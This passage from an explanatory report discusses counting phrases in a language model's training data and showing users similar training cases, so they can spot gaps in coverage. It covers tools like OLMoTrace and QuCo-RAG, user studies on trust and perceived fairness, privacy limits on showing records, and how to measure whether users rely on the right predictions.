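| 2 | poet met the painter |
| 4 | the painter |
| 1 | the poet met the painter |

Both occurrences of "the" are now next to each other, at the bottom. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last rows of the block that starts with it. It looks at the middle row, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. With 5 trillion tokens this takes about 42 steps. The number of rows in the block is the count, and the positions in those rows identify the documents that contain the phrase.

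The index takes seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues built it for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine, using 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if the phrase is 1,000 tokens long. The engine can also find documents that contain a combination of terms, such as "Dante" and "Florence". It finds every occurrence of a string but no text that differs from it. The approximate indexes that developers use for embeddings can miss matches.

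#### A common fact and a rare one

Suppose a model states that Dante was born in Florence and that Ada Penhallow, an invented minor poet, was born in Looe, Cornwall. The counts below are also invented.

| Search | Dante | Ada Penhallow |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that name the poet | 300,000 | 12 |
| Documents that also name the stated birthplace | 60,000 (Florence) | 4 (Looe) |
| Documents that also name a rival town | 70,000 (Rome) | 3 (Truro) |
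| Exact phrase "was born in", with the stated birthplace | 900 | 0 |
| Exact phrase "was born in", with the rival town | 2 | 0 |

More documents link Dante with Rome than with Florence, because people write about Dante and Rome for many reasons. Searching for the exact phrase settles which city the documents give as his birthplace. The 60,000 documents are too many to read, but a random sample of 50 would show roughly how many give his birthplace.

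Searching for the exact phrase doesn't help with Penhallow, because the few people who wrote about her worded it differently. But there are only four documents, so a user can read them all. Two are copies of one obituary, which calls her "a native of Looe", and the other two are about a poetry festival held in Looe. The model's answer is correct, but the training text contains only one independent source for it, so the user should check it elsewhere.

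### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes both its OLMo language models and the data it trains them on. Its OLMoTrace tool links parts of a model's answer to matching training documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, does not run past the end of a sentence, and is not part of a longer match.
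2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each one, so long stretches with unusual words get the lowest scores. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the answer, and colour them by relevance.

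For the largest model it supports, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds. In an answer about the Space Needle in Seattle, for example, the tool highlights the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair." The user can open a matching document and often follow a link to the original web page.

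Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it. Influence functions are meant to estimate causes, but they take far too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. The paper also suggests that people use the tool to check facts, which fits a little awkwardly with the warning. The suggestion makes sense if users only start from the match and then judge the original page.

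Documents with matching words are not always on the right topic. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 63 per cent of the first-listed documents as on topic, and 55 per cent of the first five. Its ratings of an earlier version of the tool mostly agreed with those of one human expert, with a correlation of 0.73.

The display is also poorly suited to finding gaps. Because it keeps a fixed share of stretches, it highlights something in almost any answer, just as a k-nearest search always returns k cases. The limit of ten documents makes a phrase that occurs 11 times look the same as one that occurs 11,000 times. Showing each phrase's count would take almost no extra computation, since the suffix array already provides it.

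### Relevant documents and factual accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues provided early evidence that these counts matter. They tested several families of language models, all from 2022 or before, on trivia questions grouped by the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

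Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them from a training set, and trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on what remained. This model did much worse than one trained on the full set on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference for rare facts, because the original model usually got them wrong too.

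The deletion removed about 30 per cent of the training set, so some of the drop may come from having less text overall. A bigger limitation for finding gaps is that the researchers discarded questions with no relevant documents, because they thought a count of zero was probably an error in recognising names. Their curve therefore does not show what happens when the training set has no relevant documents.

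Later work supports this general pattern. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of Pythia-12B, another model with open training data, rose with the frequency of both the entity and the name used for it in the question. A model may therefore do worse on a person who appears often in its training data if the user gives a rare version of their name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with only pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern from which to work out a birthday.

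A model can also answer a question correctly without having learned the relevant fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo-2. Larger countries tend to have more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could often pick the larger of two countries just by picking the one with more mentions.

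### Using counts as a warning

Detecting an error in a single answer is a harder test of a count than showing that accuracy rises with it on average. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted strings of one to five tokens in 1.3 trillion tokens of training text and tested whether the counts could separate the correct answers of a model trained on that text from its wrong ones. On general knowledge questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher question count than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60 per cent of the time. The probability the model assigned to its answer was a better guide. Very frequent answers were often wrong because they tended to be stock phrases.

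Adding counts to the model's probabilities slightly raised the accuracy of a simple decision tree on two sets of questions, from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent and from 71.2 to 72.8 per cent. On a third set, accuracy rose from 58.8 to 72.7 per cent, but a plain cut-off on the model's probability had already reached 64.2 per cent, and the results varied widely between runs. One branch of the tree isolated 57 wrong outputs. In all the published examples from that branch, the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer. Catching these errors is useful, but they are unrelated to missing knowledge.

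*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got better results by counting names instead of strings in general. Its system decides when a language model should look something up. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the people, places and works in the question occur in the training text, and searches Wikipedia if the average is below 1,000. It then checks each sentence the model writes. If a sentence links two names that never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the system searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

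In one example, the model has to name the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title is rare, so the system searches before the model answers, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. The model then names his mother as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occur together in the training text, which triggers another search, and the model corrects the answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

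On 1,000 questions that need several steps like these, a small OLMo-2 model got 20.1 per cent exactly right without searching and 32.7 per cent with this system. The best competing method, which uses signals from inside the model, reached 25.3 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from better search queries, because the system leaves the suspect name out of its query while some competing methods include it. But choosing when to search also seems to help in itself, because the model got 27.6 per cent right with only the check on the question switched on, compared with 23.7 per cent when it searched once for every question using the same query.

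The check on names missed about half of the false sentences in a sample of wrong answers. In 59 to 68 per cent of the misses, the two names occurred together but the model had stated the wrong relation between them, such as calling someone's sister their mother. Searching for the whole phrase as well raised detection from about 50 per cent to between 77 and 81 per cent, but required 39 to 51 per cent more searches.

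Because the sample contained only wrong answers, it does not show how often the check flags true sentences. Min and colleagues point out that a false alarm only makes their system run an unnecessary search. But people who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings, so a developer should measure the false-alarm rate before showing these flags to users.

*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses similar counts as a reward in training. In its audit of 700 sentences, the share that were true rose steadily across five bands of increasing co-occurrence count. The paper also notes that the counts can penalise rare facts and reward false claims about familiar names. A low count is a reason for a user to check an answer, but a high count is only weak reassurance that the answer is true.

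### What the counts miss

Exact search misses paraphrases and alternative names. A search for "New York City" misses documents that say only "NYC" unless the developer lists both names. The problem can be severe in computer code, because programmers often rename the variables in code they reuse. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other files also contained.

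Even strings of ordinary language are often missing from the training text. Zhang and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the five-token strings in one set of questions never occurred there, including the start of phrases as simple as "asked king to send him". It is therefore normal for a long string to have a count of zero, but more suspicious when two names that ought to occur together never do.

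Duplicates make coverage look better than it is, as with the two copies of Penhallow's obituary. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in OLMo's pretraining data. Removing the copies before counting gives a better estimate of the number of independent sources. The full count may still be a better guide to what the model has memorized, because the model was trained on every copy.

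Many documents can also repeat the same false statement. A search for the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon would return pages that assert it and pages that debunk it, often in the same words. The count measures how often pages mention the claim, and someone would have to read a sample to see whether they assert or debunk it.

Some answers combine facts from several documents. One document may name the director of a film and another his mother, so a model could answer correctly even if no document mentions the film and the mother together. Counting only documents that mention both would wrongly suggest a gap in the training data. Checking each step separately, as Min and colleagues do, avoids this error when the model writes out its steps.

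Later training stages need their own counts. After pretraining, developers train a model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. For OLMo-2-32B, this post-training data has 1.6 billion tokens out of 4,611 billion, or about 0.03 per cent, so it would be hard to see in a combined count, yet it has a large effect on how the model answers. OLMoTrace covers all the stages, and in one example it traced a line of a mathematical solution to the post-training data. However, no index of documents can cover everything a model learns from, because in reinforcement learning the model also learns from its own attempts at a task.

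*DebugLM* (2026) proposes a different way to cover several stages. Developers label the sources during training, and the model learns to name the datasets behind a response. It names them when developers switch on a debugging mode. The method does not depend on matching words, but the model predicts the sources and could be wrong. The method also gives no count, and developers cannot apply it to a finished model without more training.

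Counts reveal some changes since training but not others. A company founded last month will have a count of zero, which correctly shows that the model has no information about it. But if a country elected a new president last month, the training text will still contain thousands of documents that name the old one. This is concept shift, and as with ordinary training cases, the counts will make the outdated answer look well supported.

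### Training text and documents fetched for an answer

The links that many chatbots show beside their answers usually point to documents that the system fetched after the user asked the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection such as the web or Wikipedia and gives the results to the model to use in writing its answer. OLMoTrace instead searches the training data after the answer is complete, so its results cannot change what the model wrote.

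Fetched documents can make up for sparse coverage. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. An answer with good sources may therefore be on a topic that the training data barely covered. An answer can also be false even if there are thousands of matching training documents. QuCo-RAG uses counts from the training data to decide when to search, and gets the facts from Wikipedia.

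Liu and colleagues report no user study of OLMoTrace, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing a language model's training text helps people judge its answers. The closest is *PaperTrail* (2026), a study with 26 participants. A display linking claims to evidence in research papers lowered participants' trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

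### Whose training data outsiders can search

All of these methods need access to the training text, which few developers allow. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, for example, but their developers have not disclosed the training data. The OLMo models are the main current exception, and researchers can also search the training data of older models such as Pythia, BLOOM and RedPajama-INCITE. Infini-gram has a public website for searching several of these datasets.

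Outsiders can search an open collection as a stand-in for a closed model's training text. This is reasonable for well-known facts because most developers draw on the same web pages, books and encyclopedias. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five collections, and the counts ranked the questions very similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's data to decide when GPT-5-chat should search, and GPT-5-chat's score rose from 50.1 to 59.7 per cent. Neither result covers licensed or private data, so a closed model may have been trained on a fact that is missing from the stand-in.

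The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), this duty began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The official template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and how the developer processed them.

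In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for these summaries and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, for the models Apertus, SmolLM3, Bielik and Bria 3.2. Microsoft had published a similar document for Phi-4, but it left out much of what the template requires. The search took place before enforcement was due to begin, so other developers may have published summaries since.

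Even a complete summary of the training data is too broad to show whether the data covers a particular question. Bielik's summary, for example, mentions Polish and EU legal and administrative material and the Wikipedia editions in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. A Kashubian speaker can learn from this that the model was trained on some Kashubian text, but they would need to search the text itself to find out whether the training data includes anything about their town.

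## Presenting the cases, and what this does to trust and perceived fairness

The builder of a program that retrieves similar cases has to decide which ones to show and how to describe them. This matters most when the training data contains few cases like the new one, because users can take the same few cases as support for a prediction or as a warning about it.

### Choosing the words

The applicant on £55,000 shows how much depends on the wording. The lender's model predicts that this person will repay. The three nearest borrowers earned £24,000, £21,000 and £17,000, and only the last of them defaulted. All three of these messages to a loan officer would be accurate:

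| Wording | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "A similar borrower, who earned £24,000, repaid." | A real case, with an income to compare with the applicant's | The default, the number of cases, and how loosely the lender is using "similar" |
| "2 of the 3 most similar borrowers repaid (67%)." | The number of cases, and the default | The distance (the applicant on £18,000 would get the same message) |
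| "The training data contain no borrower with an income within £10,000 of this applicant's. The closest earned £31,000 less." | The gap in the data and its size | The recorded outcomes |

The third wording is best here. It omits the outcomes, but the outcomes of such distant borrowers are weak evidence, and the officer could open the records to see them. It still needs a sentence about what to do next, such as passing the application to a senior colleague.

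Percentages need their denominators, as in "6 of 10 (60%)", and giving the size of the whole training set instead is not enough. The model learned from 4,222 cases, but only ten of those people match Iliana.

Distances are easiest to understand in the units of a recorded feature, such as "£31,000 less". For a distance in an embedding, the builder can give the rank instead, as in "This scan is farther from the training scans than 995 of 1,000 ordinary scans." Words like "similar" and "close" are fine if the builder sets a distance threshold for them and the program uses them only within it.

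Microsoft's design guidance on explaining a system through similar examples recommends showing a small set first and letting users open more. It warns against showing too many or too few examples and against using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users. It also recommends diverse examples, to show different kinds of similarity without repetition. This suits someone learning how a system works, but a diverse selection may not have the same mix of outcomes as the full set. If 19 of the 20 most similar borrowers repaid and the screen shows one who repaid and one who defaulted, the reader sees an even split. A tally of all 20 outcomes above the examples would correct this.

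A display also needs a message for inputs with no close cases. In the reoffending study by Dodge and colleagues, when the program found no exact match, it showed only the features and outcome of the nearest person. A reader would have to compare the two people feature by feature to notice the mismatch. One more sentence would have been enough: "Nobody in the training data matches this defendant on all five features."

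### One case, a comparison or a counterexample

Gates and colleagues compared four layouts in their drink-driving study. The data described 85 people leaving a pub, with their gender, build, how much they had drunk, what they had eaten and how long they had stayed. Each of the 89 participants saw 12 predictions, three in each layout:

- the most similar case alone
- that case with a short table of similarities and differences
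- that case with the same comparison in sentences
- that case next to a counterexample, the most similar case with the opposite outcome

Participants used a five-point scale to rate their trust in the system's future decisions, whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the decision, and whether the explanation was convincing.

The first three layouts did not differ significantly from one another. Participants rated the counterexample 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the table on all three questions. About half gave the single case a higher average trust rating than the version with a counterexample, and fewer than a quarter did the reverse. Gates and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a counterexample should help people judge how far the first case applies.

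Lower trust was not necessarily a worse result, since about half of the 12 predictions were wrong and nobody told the participants which. The ratings also depended on whether the prediction was wrong, and the convincingness and trust ratings depended on how similar the retrieved case was. Wrong predictions and less similar cases seem to have lowered the ratings, although the researchers say they cannot be sure. A larger drop in trust for wrong predictions than for correct ones would be the best sign that the counterexample had helped, but the researchers report no test for this.

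A counterexample is also a crude way to show disagreement among similar cases. Any data set with both outcomes contains a nearest opposite case, so the layout looks much the same whether the neighbours are split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. The opposite case may be much farther away than the supporting one. To show conflict without exaggerating it, a builder could first give how the neighbours split, then the counterexample with its distance.

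Most participants were young, and 90 per cent had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so other users may react differently. The best layout may also depend on the subject. Gates and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Doyle's group in which people judging treatment for bronchiolitis, a lung infection, preferred cases nearer the decision boundary over the most similar ones, but people judging drink-driving cases did not.

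### Telling people about the whole training set

A builder can also describe the training data as a whole. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) adapted datasheets, standard forms that document a data set for developers, into questions and answers for ordinary users. The answers covered how the data was collected and labelled, which groups it contained, its recommended uses, its known problems and some general facts.

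They showed these explanations to 27 people, from beginners to people with machine learning experience. Each participant considered four imaginary systems. For two of them, which recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, the explanations revealed obvious problems: small samples, unbalanced groups and a history of errors. For the other two, which assessed university applications and identified speakers, the data looked fairly balanced. The table gives the median ratings.

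| Rating (possible range) | Balanced data | Data with problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 |
| How well the explanation conveyed the data (1–7) | 6 | 6 |

The differences in trust, fairness and comfort were statistically significant. However, the problems always appeared with the same two systems, and people may distrust software that recommends bail decisions whatever its training data. The problems also appeared together, so the ratings cannot show how much a small sample alone matters. Even when the problems were obvious, the median ratings for trust and fairness were slightly above the middle of the scale.

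The interviews give clearer evidence that people used the information. Five participants trusted the systems more just because an explanation existed, while the other 22 said their trust depended on its contents. Eighteen named the make-up of the data as the most influential part. One beginner said nothing else mattered until they had seen a large enough sample. Two people with machine learning experience looked for their own group in the charts. One of them reasoned that if only 1 per cent of a university's data came from Indian students, the model might not work for an Indian applicant. A neighbour count could give a more precise check, because it would also take the applicant's grades and subject into account.

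Some of the experts worried that ordinary users would not understand the explanations, but the beginners found them easy. An expert in an earlier round of interviews worried that a list of known problems would lead people to complain even if the system was fair. Showing neighbour counts carries the same risk, which is a reason to word the warning carefully. But hiding the count would also hide it from people with good reason to complain.

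These results consist of ratings and interviews about imaginary systems. In a shorter paper, *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt (2021) call for objective measures as well. They also point out that common fairness questionnaires, which come from workplace research, may miss how fairness depends on context.

### When people compare explanations

The main evidence that people find similar cases less fair than other explanations comes from two experiments. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, invented people who had received bad news from a computer. It had refused them a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or frozen their bank account. One of them is Sarah, a 35-year-old driver who did not get the cheapest insurance. She could receive any of four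 explanations:

- **Input influence:** plus and minus signs show how strongly each factor, such as her age or night driving, affected her predicted chance of an accident.
- **Sensitivity:** she would have qualified if she had driven 700 miles a month or less, or done at most 10 per cent of her driving at night.
- **Demographic:** 29 per cent of female drivers qualified, as did 31 per cent of drivers in their thirties, and so on.
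- **Case-based:** the decision drew on thousands of similar cases, such as Claire, a 38-year-old with similar driving habits who had one accident in the following year.

The first online study split 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it used appropriate factors, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation made a significant difference only to ratings of the fairness of the process in the loan cases (p = 0.046) and the appropriateness of the factors (p = 0.001).

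In the second study, 65 people saw all four styles for the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned that person down. This time, the style affected ratings of fairness and of the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the outcome. The case-based style scored consistently below the sensitivity style and sometimes below the others.

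Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the details of each person. Someone who receives a single refusal may therefore care little about the style, but someone who applies to several lenders may notice differences between styles. In either situation, the sensitivity explanation is more practical because Sarah can learn from it what she could change, whereas she can't act on Claire's accident.

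The case-based message was also weak evidence. It mentioned "thousands of similar cases" but described only one, without giving a count, the range of outcomes or how similar the others were. In interviews with 19 other people, one participant complained, "I don't know how many previous customers they're basing it on". Another pointed out that one employee's poor performance after a promotion did not mean that a similar colleague would also do badly. Stating that, say, 140 of the 200 most similar drivers had an accident would have answered the first complaint and part of the second. The study therefore tests the single-case format more than similar cases in general. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in length and layout may have affected the ratings.

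### Fairness ratings for the reoffending model

Dodge and colleagues used the same four styles but generated the explanations from a real model, the logistic regression that made the prediction about Iliana. They recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw only one style, so about 40 people saw the case-based explanations.

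Participants imagined software that helps a judge decide on bail. For each of six defendants, they read the person's details, made their own prediction, and then saw the model's prediction with its explanation. They rated their agreement with the statement "How the software made the prediction was fair" from 1 to 7 and gave a reason.

The experiment included two sources of unfairness. Half of the participants saw a model trained on the original data, which are known to be racially biased, and half saw one trained on data adjusted to reduce the bias. Each participant also saw six defendants, including two for whom changing the recorded race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated the adjusted model as fairer (p = 0.03), and they rated predictions as less fair when race could reverse them (p < 0.001).

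The effect of the explanation style was much less clear. The case-based style looked worse only after the researchers adjusted for people's existing views on machine learning and on the use of race. It then scored lower than the input-influence style (p = 0.06) and the demographic style (p = 0.08), and an overall comparison of the four styles gave p = 0.10. None of these results meets the usual 0.05 threshold. Dodge and colleagues call the two comparisons marginally significant and take them as evidence that people generally see case-based explanations as less fair. That is a generous reading of p-values this high, especially with several pairs of styles to compare. People's existing attitude to machine learning was far more clearly related to their ratings (p < 0.001).

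In their written reasons, some participants said that they learned little from the cases about how the model reached its prediction. Others thought that there were too few matches, or that too small a share of them supported the prediction. One objected that a defendant had been "compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom just over half had reoffended. This objection is statistically sound. If 12 of the 22 reoffended, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reoffending rate runs from about 35 to 73 per cent, so the matches are weak evidence for either prediction.

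Such weak support was common. For 24 per cent of the test data, between 45 and 55 per cent of the identical training cases had the predicted label. Some of these test cases may also be among the 16 per cent whose matches contradicted the prediction, since 48 per cent agreement, for example, counts as both. Between 24 and 40 per cent of the test data therefore had at least one of these problems.

The participants also saw more uncertain predictions than a real user would. Changing the person's race reversed the original model's prediction in only 23 of the 1,056 test cases, about 2 per cent, but these made up a third of the cases each participant rated. All of them lay very close to the decision boundary, with the model's confidence averaging 52 per cent. The oversampling made sense for a study of racial bias, but it probably made the case-based explanations look less convincing than they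 would in ordinary use.

### Disliking the format or noticing weak evidence

Dodge later cited both experiments in the first of his four arguments against case-based explanation, which is that users dislike it. If people dislike the format itself, they should rate it poorly even when hundreds of close cases support the prediction. If they are reacting to weak evidence, their ratings should fall mainly when the cases are few, distant or conflicting. The lower ratings would then be warranted, and a builder who changed the format to raise them would remove a useful warning.

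Some participants did object to the format. One participant in the reoffending study asked, "is anyone really identical if more things considered". Several people in the interviews by Binns and colleagues thought it wrong to judge anyone by the behaviour of others, and a larger number of neighbours would not satisfy them. Those who wanted to know how the model worked also had a fair complaint about soundness.

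Other results fit the idea that people noticed weak evidence. In the reoffending study, ratings fell for predictions that changing the person's race could reverse. They fell further with case-based explanations than with input influence, although this difference was again marginal (p = 0.07). The case-based explanations never mentioned this effect of race, but they could show that the matching cases were divided, as one would expect so close to the decision boundary. Nearly all the people who questioned the quality of the underlying data had also seen case-based or demographic explanations, which is a point in favour of using these styles to look for gaps in the training data.

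Dodge also argues that the cases often fail to support the prediction or even contradict it. If this is why people gave low ratings, then user dislike is largely the same problem, not a separate argument. The ratings also measured perceived fairness and justice, but a person can find an explanation useful precisely because it reveals that a decision was unfair.

The lower ratings are probably due partly to weak evidence and partly to the lack of information about the model's reasoning. The two experiments cannot show how much each contributed, because neither varied the neighbour count independently of everything else. Binns and colleagues always described one case. In the reoffending study, the count changed from defendant to defendant along with the label agreement, the person's record and the prediction.

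A better experiment would show two groups the same defendant, prediction and percentage, but tell one group that 6 of 10 matching people reoffended and the other that 600 of 1,000 did. A third group could read that 950 of 1,000 did. If ratings were equally low in all three groups, the format would be the likely cause. If they rose with the number of matching people or with the share who reoffended, people would be responding to the evidence. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each person rates one case, reliably detecting a half-point difference between two groups would require about 140 people in each.

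### Whether people notice unrepresentative data

Other researchers have directly varied what people learn about the training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* reports three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, using a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. The experiments tested whether people realise that leaving out or misrepresenting some races in the training data can make a system work better for others. Participants generally did not recognise bias from how representative the data was.

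According to Penn State's account of the research, most participants noticed no bias in any of the three scenarios. In the last experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify bias, often only when it involved unhappy images of Black people. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion in the training data even when it was in front of them.

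This contrasts with the interviews by Anik and Bunt, in which 12 of the 27 participants said that the charts of different groups clearly showed possible biases. One possible reason is that Anik and Bunt summarised the data in charts and listed known problems, so people did not have to find the pattern themselves, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Still, a builder should not assume that users will notice what a set of retrieved faces has in common. If 18 of the 20 nearest training images labelled "unhappy" show people of one race, the builder should include that count in the display.

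Reassuring information could instead make users trust a system so much that they overlook its biased performance. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* reports an experiment with 597 people that tested whether signs of racial diversity among the training images and the people who labelled them have this effect.

In a related experiment with 430 people, Chen and Sundar (2023) varied the quality of the data labels, who had supplied them, and whether the system's performance looked biased. Good labelling made the training data seem more credible, which raised trust, but not when the system showed bias. Many real users would be less protected from trusting a biased system, because they see one prediction at a time and may never see enough to detect a pattern.

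According to Penn State's report on that study, people's trust fell when they thought the system was biased, but their desire to use it in future did not. The researchers suggest letting users see a sample of the labelled data. Retrieved neighbours are such a sample, chosen for their relevance to the user's case.

In these experiments, participants learn about a data set as a whole. A data set can be diverse overall and still contain nobody like a particular applicant, so the results do not show how people would respond to a low neighbour count for their own case.

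### Privacy and access to the training cases

Finally, Dodge argues that case-based explanation requires the explainer to still have access to the training data and to have permission to show them. He imagines a robot that makes a mistake with a delivery to a customer called Alice, and asks whether she should be able to see records of earlier deliveries, and whether the answer would change if she were a developer.

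A combination of ordinary details can identify someone even after their name is removed. Claire's description gives her age, years of driving, monthly mileage and share of night driving. A colleague who knows some of these could recognise her and learn about her accident. Claire is fictional, but a real insurer that used this format would disclose a customer's record to a stranger.

Counts reveal less about individuals than case records do. Reporting that six of 10 matching people reoffended does not show which six. But if all 10 had reoffended, anyone who knew that a certain person was in the data and fitted the description would know that person had reoffended. Small groups are more likely to share a single outcome, so privacy is hardest to protect where the data is sparse, which is also where the user most needs a warning.

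A minimum count is a reasonable compromise. If there are fewer than five matches, for example, the display could show "fewer than 5 similar cases" without any outcomes. This keeps the warning about coverage and leaves out only a percentage that would have been unreliable. It also hides the difference between four cases and none, so staff with permission to see the records might need the exact count.

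Repeated searches can defeat this protection. Suppose an applicant enters one income and reads that 7 of 8 similar borrowers repaid, then raises the income by £100 and reads that 7 of 7 did. If the only change is that one borrower has dropped out of the radius, that borrower must have defaulted. The lender could limit the number of searches, round the counts or add a little random noise to them. An error of two cases hardly matters in a count of 300, but it could turn a count of zero into two, so the builder should set the warning threshold high enough to allow for it.

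Another substitute is to show synthetic cases, which are artificial records made by a program trained to imitate the real ones. These can hide gaps, because the program can generate a plausible borrower on £55,000 even though the training data contain none. The neighbour count and distances must therefore come from the real data, and the synthetic record must be clearly labelled as an illustration. The builder also has to check that the program has not copied a real person's record.

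Rounding the details of a real record is less likely to suggest coverage that the training data lacks. "A driver in her late thirties with more than 15 years' experience" still gives Sarah a useful comparison and fits many more people than Claire's exact details. This works for records with a few familiar features. Rounding has no equivalent for a photograph of a face, because blurring it enough to protect the person may remove the details that made it similar.

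The other demand, continued access, may be easier to meet when the data have few features. For the reoffending model, the developers could make a table showing how many people reoffended and how many did not for each of the 200 combinations of feature values. After deleting the individual records, they could still use the table to reproduce the note about exact matches for every defendant, although its small counts would need the same protection as any others. For images, they could keep the embeddings and the labels, which are enough to calculate neighbour counts, distances and label agreement. But they could no longer look at the retrieved pictures, which is the simplest way to check for feature collapse.

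Different people can also have different levels of access. A loan applicant might see the neighbour count and a general description of the closest cases, while an auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the records themselves. Alice could then learn that the robot had few earlier deliveries like hers without seeing where any of the other packages went.

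## Testing whether users rely on the right predictions

Ratings of trust and fairness record what people think of a system, but a builder also has to find out what they do with its predictions. The overall agreement rate, which is the share of predictions a person accepts, can't separate good judgement from bad because it counts correct and incorrect predictions alike.

Suppose a lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and two loan officers each accept 80 of its predictions. The first accepts the 80 correct predictions and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The second accepts 64 correct predictions and 16 wrong ones, about what you would expect from someone who rejected every fifth prediction without looking. Because there are only two possible outcomes, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer. The first officer is therefore right about all 100 applicants and the second about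 68, which is 12 fewer than the model alone.

If q is the model's accuracy, a_r the agreement with correct predictions and a_w the agreement with wrong ones, then for two outcomes

final accuracy = q · a_r + (1 − q)(1 − a_w)

People improve on the model only if they reject more wrong predictions than correct ones. This gets harder as models get better. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, it makes two errors in every hundred predictions. Someone who catches both but also rejects three correct predictions will do worse than the model.

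Familiar and unfamiliar inputs need separate agreement rates too, because a warning about sparse coverage should change decisions mainly where coverage is sparse. Suppose one in five wrong predictions concerns an unfamiliar input, and a display cuts agreement with those from 80 to 40 per cent while agreement with the rest stays at 80. Overall agreement with wrong predictions then falls only to 72 per cent, a change that a small study could easily miss. A display can also lower agreement with wrong predictions by making people suspicious of every prediction, without helping them understand the training data.

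Studies should count referrals separately. A doctor who sends an unfamiliar scan to a colleague has acted sensibly even if the model's prediction turns out to be right, because having few similar training cases removes a reason to trust the prediction but doesn't show that it is wrong.

### Doctors reading heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) measured users' agreement with correct and wrong predictions separately. The neural network in the study sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into four classes, three of which are heart rhythm disturbances.

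| Class of heartbeat | Share of the data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7.1% | 95.7% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Fusion | 0.8% | 70.4% |
| All | 100% | 98.3% |

The researchers did not add artificial variants to the rare classes, because they wanted to see whether their display would reveal the shortage. Fusion beats make up 0.8 per cent of the 81,123 training cases, or about 650, which is more than 20 times the rule-of-thumb minimum of 30. By that rule, counting the cases in each class would not have revealed a shortage of fusion beats, even though the network gets three in ten of them wrong.

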